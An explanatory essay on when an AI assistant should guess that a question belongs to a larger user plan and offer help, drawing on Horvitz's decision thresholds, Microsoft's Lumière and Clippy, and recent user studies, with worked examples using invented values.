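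Users don't always type the thoughts that would show whether a request belongs to a plan. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts the thoughts people had while talking to an assistant into seven kinds, one of which is the real-world reason for starting the task. Its example is someone who is preparing for the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam, and needs a study plan. Knowing this reason would show that the request belongs to a plan.

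A request can also become part of a plan after the assistant has answered it. Suppose the walker reads the distance to the Moon, remembers that it is their turn to write the pub quiz, and asks for nine more facts like it. The first request was unplanned and the second is planned, so a single label for the conversation would be wrong about one of them. Labeling each message separately, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this. The assistant should not conclude that the walker had the quiz in mind when they made the first request.

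Sometimes even the user doesn't know whether a request belongs to a plan. The person who asked about the Saturday bus to the hills may still have been deciding whether to go. Someone in this position who has to answer yes or no may answer differently on another day.

Long-term memory will often help. An assistant that remembers the pupil's scale model can make sense of the Moon question at once. But the more plans an assistant remembers, the more easily it can find a purpose for a question that has none. Suppose it has stored 40 of a user's past projects, and each has a 2% chance of seeming relevant to an idle question by coincidence. The chance that at least one will seem relevant is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With only five stored projects, it would be about 10%. These numbers are invented too, and real projects would overlap.

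*From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026), which tests how well assistants adapt to individual users, handles this sensibly in its instructions for generating casual chats. The model may use a user's research topic or current project as background, but it must not start discussing the research or switch to helping with a task.

A remembered project is evidence that a new question belongs to it only if people with that project ask the question more often than other people do. Someone halfway through writing a novel set on the Moon probably asks about its distance more often than most people. Someone who bought a telescope for a nephew's birthday two years ago probably doesn't, and the assistant may still treat the gift as a current project because the person never mentioned that the birthday had passed.

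## What an assistant should do when it cannot tell

When an assistant cannot tell whether the question about the Moon belongs to a plan, it can give the distance and stop, or it can also offer help with whatever the distance might be for. The better choice depends on how likely a plan is, how much a welcome offer would help, and how much an unwelcome one would annoy the user.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out how a program can choose between doing nothing, asking the user and acting in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft's email software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment in response. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on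 the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

### When an offer is worth making

Horvitz considers four outcomes, because the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. He gives each outcome a value, and the program should act if acting has the higher average value once the probabilities are taken into account. For an assistant that might offer help with a supposed plan, the rule comes down to this:

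offer help if P × gain > (1 − P) × cost

An offer is worth making when P, the chance that the user has the plan, is above loss / (gain + loss). The gain is how much better off the offer leaves a user who has the plan, and the loss is how much worse off it leaves a user who doesn't. At that threshold, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

Suppose an unwanted offer does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The assistant should then make an offer only if the chance that the request belongs to a plan is above 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75. For the bare Moon question, that chance was 0.35. The expected benefit of an offer was 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 and the expected harm was 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, so the assistant should only answer the question. When the user added "I need it for Friday", the chance rose to 0.89. The expected benefit is now 0.89 and the expected harm is 0.33, so the assistant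 should make an offer.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much harm an unwanted offer does compared with the good a wanted one does. If an unwanted offer did only half as much harm as a wanted one did good, the threshold would be one in three, and even the bare question would get an offer. Two people could agree about how many users have plans and still disagree about what the assistant should do, because one of them minds unwanted offers more.

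The offer also has to suit the plan. Schoolwork accounted for only about 0.51 of the 0.89, so an offer to help with a school project would not meet the threshold. An offer to convert the distance to a smaller scale or another unit would suit more of the possible plans.

Horvitz points out that the threshold rises when someone is deep in another task, because interrupting them does more harm, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help them does more harm. So an assistant should be slower to make offers to Timna, who has broken off from studying to ask about the Moon, than to a traveller whose train leaves in four minutes. The timing of an offer matters too, since people using LookOut wanted more time to read a long message than a short one before the program offered to do anything about it.

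### The paperclip

Microsoft had already tried guessing at users' goals on a much larger scale. The Office Assistant, an animated character that came with Office 97, appeared by default as a paperclip that people called Clippy. It grew partly out of a research project called Lumière, described in *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper first presented in 1998.

The researchers first had people stand in for the software. Volunteers did tasks in Excel while experts in another room, who hadn't been told what the tasks were, watched their screens and typed advice. The experts could work out what the volunteers were doing, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did a lot of damage. Although the volunteers knew that the help system was experimental, they took the advice seriously and tried out the features it mentioned. The experts concluded from this that they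 had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...".

Lumière's prototype for Excel used signs such as opening one menu after another, undoing an action, or suddenly pausing to estimate which of about 40 problems the user might have. It separately estimated the probability that the user wanted any help at that moment. If that probability passed a level the user had set, a small window appeared with an offer of help. If the user ignored it, the window closed with a brief apology. The prototype didn't repeat the offer until its leading guesses had changed.

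The separate estimate of whether the user needs help addresses the mistake of leaving "no further plan" off the list. The prototype could assign a fairly high probability to the user needing help with a chart, if they needed help at all, and still assign a low probability to their needing any.

The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped was simpler. It covered thousands of possible goals, but it considered only a few recent actions and kept no record of what the user already knew how to do. Its statistical guesses were available only when the user asked for help. In an example from Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, someone who clicked Print, cancelled, and clicked Print again could then ask for help and get a suggestion about printing. The unprompted tips came from a fairly simple set of rules. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his own account of the work, that the researchers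 worried about this plan because they thought the tips would distract people.

People remember Clippy, the Microsoft Office paperclip, for one rule. When somebody typed "Dear", a name, and the return key, it said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on the feature, calls this "the mistake" in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. Anyone who accepted the offer got a very complicated series of letter options, most of which went unused.

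The guess must have been right nearly every time, since people who type "Dear Aunt Ruth" are usually writing a letter. But most of them already know how to write one. So P in the rule has to be the chance that the user would welcome help with the plan, which may be much lower than the chance that they have one. If one in five of the people who need the distance to the Moon for Friday would rather just have the number, the chance that an offer is welcome is 0.89 × 0.8, or about 0.71, and the assistant should not make the offer.

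People had other reasons to dislike the paperclip. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* reports that experienced users found it condescending, while new users tired of its repeated suggestions. It also interrupted people who were concentrating on something else. Swartz's student thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that a character's appearance and manners affect how people respond to it, so some of the hostility may have had little to do with the paperclip's guesses about users' goals. By April 2001 Microsoft had stopped turning the assistant on by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

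Sinofsky and the researchers disagree about how much it would have helped the Office 97 assistant to guess users' goals more accurately. Sinofsky says one of the researchers later blamed its failure on Microsoft for not using enough of their technology. He thinks the technology wasn't good enough, because Office users had too many possible things to do at any moment. Office 97 left out the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt, so its failure doesn't show who is right. Today's language models are far better at working out what people are doing, but they could still offer help to someone who is writing a personal letter and doesn't want any.

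### Answering, offering, asking and acting

Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user about the goal. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't have the goal, and less good when they do. It therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user has the goal lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, doing nothing is better, and above the higher one, acting is better.

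An assistant that answers in words can also add a remark that the user can skip. The table compares four responses to the Moon question. The values are invented. A plain answer counts as zero, and P is the chance that the user has a plan and would welcome help with it.

| Response | Value if help is welcome | Value if it isn't | Average when P = 0.35 | Average when P = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
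| Give the distance and stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the distance and add one optional remark | 1 | −3 | −1.6 | 0.56 |
| Ask what it is for before answering | 2 | −12 | −7.1 | 0.46 |
| Guess, and write a whole lesson on scale models | 3 | −31 | −19.1 | −0.74 |

With these values, a plain answer is best up to a probability of 0.75, an optional remark from 0.75 to 0.90, a question from 0.90 to 0.95, and acting on the guess above 0.95. Asking scores badly at low probabilities because the walker has to explain themselves before learning how far away the Moon is.

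An assistant has much more reason to ask a question when it can't give a useful answer without knowing more. If someone asks for a table at a restaurant, the assistant has to find out how many people are coming, whatever the dinner is for. That question concerns only the immediate aim, so it doesn't assume the user has a larger plan. Someone who asks for a shanty about a toaster has already said enough for the assistant to write one. If it isn't funny, the user has lost a few seconds and can ask for another.

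Even an offer the user is free to ignore can become a nuisance if it follows every answer. A user who asks 30 idle questions in an evening would get 30 offers, which might be as annoying as the paperclip's repeated suggestions. Once the user ignores an offer, an assistant could do as Lumière's prototype did and not repeat it until something changes.

### People who cannot say what they want

The rule so far treats an offer as help with a plan the user already has. Some people have no plan but would like something different from what they are getting, and they might take a long time to explain this without being prompted.

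In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026), of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, studied this with recommendation feeds, the endless streams of posts on social media. In early interviews, nine of 12 regular users said they wanted something different from their feed but couldn't say what. One said they would open the search bar and just stare at it.

Xie and Qi built a program called RED-REC for these people. After the user scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, the program describes the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and mentions that the user tends to pause on travel posts. It offers three or four directions to click on, including a complete surprise, and asks at most one further question. It then replaces 20 to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

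The researchers tested RED-REC with 28 people on feeds they had deliberately filled with two or three kinds of content. Everyone tried a plain feed and a feed with a search bar. Then 14 people used RED-REC, and the other 14 used a version with the same language model, in which the chat panel only asked "How can I help you?" and waited. Participants had 15 minutes to explore in each condition.

| Condition | Average number of categories browsed |
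|---|---|
| Plain feed | 2.8 |
| Feed with search bar | 4.6 |
| Chat that waited for the user | 4.1 |
| RED-REC | 7.4 |

All 14 people with RED-REC used it, while only seven of the other 14 opened the chat panel in the first five minutes. Of the seven who didn't, four said they hadn't known what to say. The typical RED-REC user typed nothing, while the typical chat user typed 73 characters. The two groups felt about equally in control.

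This is good evidence that a program can help people who have no plan without assuming that they have one. "You tend to pause on travel posts" describes what the user did, and the user decides what to make of it. For the person who asks about Byzantium on a whim, an assistant could likewise begin with the emperors and mention that the mosaics are another place to start.

The study doesn't show that assistants should generally speak first. The feeds were repetitive by design, and the instructions invited people to change them if they felt bored, so help was unusually likely to be welcome. Unlike the chat, RED-REC also offered options to click on, which may have mattered more than who started the conversation. The program itself put new kinds of posts into the feed, so the count of categories partly measures what it served. Xie and Qi also give inconsistent figures for how many chat users wanted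 the AI to speak first. They report that 11 of the 14 said yes when asked, but elsewhere that five explicitly said so.

Each person also used RED-REC only once. Sinofsky remembers that the Office Assistant got more praise in early tests than most people would now believe, but users later grew tired of it. In the early interviews, most people liked a program that spoke up after a few minutes but expected one that commented on every refresh to be intrusive. They also wanted less prompting when concentrating, for example when comparing products before buying.

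### When a wrong guess is costly or hard to see

The wrong guesses considered so far have only tried the user's patience a little, but acting on a wrong guess can do much more harm. Consider the user who said they would love to see the mosaics in Ravenna some day. In the same invented units as before, where a welcome remark gains 1 and an unwelcome one loses 3, booking flights might gain 10 if the user really means to go and lose 500 if they don't. The assistant should then book only if the chance that they mean to go is above 500 / 510, or about 98%. Just listing some flights might gain 8 or lose 3, which lowers the threshold to about 27%.

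Horvitz advised that a program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If his LookOut program couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. Similarly, an assistant can draft an email without sending it, or fill in an order and leave the user to pay. The assistant is no more likely to guess the user's plan correctly, but a wrong guess does far less harm.

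A wrong guess also does more harm if the user doesn't notice it. Suppose an assistant moves a dentist's appointment to make room for a trip it thinks the user is planning. If it is right, the user gains 10 points. If it is wrong, a user who notices at once can move the appointment back and loses 5, but one who finds out after missing the appointment loses 200. If the assistant announces the change and 90% of users notice in time, the average loss from a mistake is 24.5, so the assistant should act only if it is more than 71% sure. If it makes the change silently and only 20% notice in time, the average loss is 161, and it should be more than 94% sure.

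Guesses about a user can stay hidden in the same way, and they may affect replies for months. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own past conversations. Each person rated up to 12 inferences, for a total of 215. Participants picked half of their inferences themselves, and the researchers' program picked the rest from those it classified as most sensitive.

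Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. They also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't worth the system knowing. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a course, and the program had recorded acting as an interest. Another said, "I only asked you one time," objecting that the program had turned a single request into a habit.

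On average, participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 if ChatGPT's maker used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to take actions for them. One participant said they would want to check such actions, at least at first. This suggests that people want more certainty before software acts on a guess, but the question combined acting on the inference with sharing it with another company, so participants may have objected to the sharing.

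The participants were few, mostly young and very familiar with AI. They were also reading a list of guesses in a study, which is different from having an assistant act on one while they are busy with something else. Their high average comfort is therefore weak evidence that people would welcome offers based on such guesses. It is better evidence that people can judge the guesses once they see them, which is a reason to show a guess before acting on it.

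### What to tell the model

Developers can include some of this in the written guidance they give their models. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should care about people's intentions. That suits the user who needs a Friday train, but a model also needs guidance for the walker, who intends nothing beyond getting an answer.

A short instruction could suit both kinds of request. It could tell the model to answer what the user asked, mention a likely next step only when something in the conversation points to one, and get the user's agreement before doing anything hard to undo. A developer could test it by sending the Moon question a few hundred times, then sending it again with "I need it for Friday" added, and counting how often the model offers a next step in each case. If the two counts are about the same, the added detail isn't affecting whether the model makes an offer.
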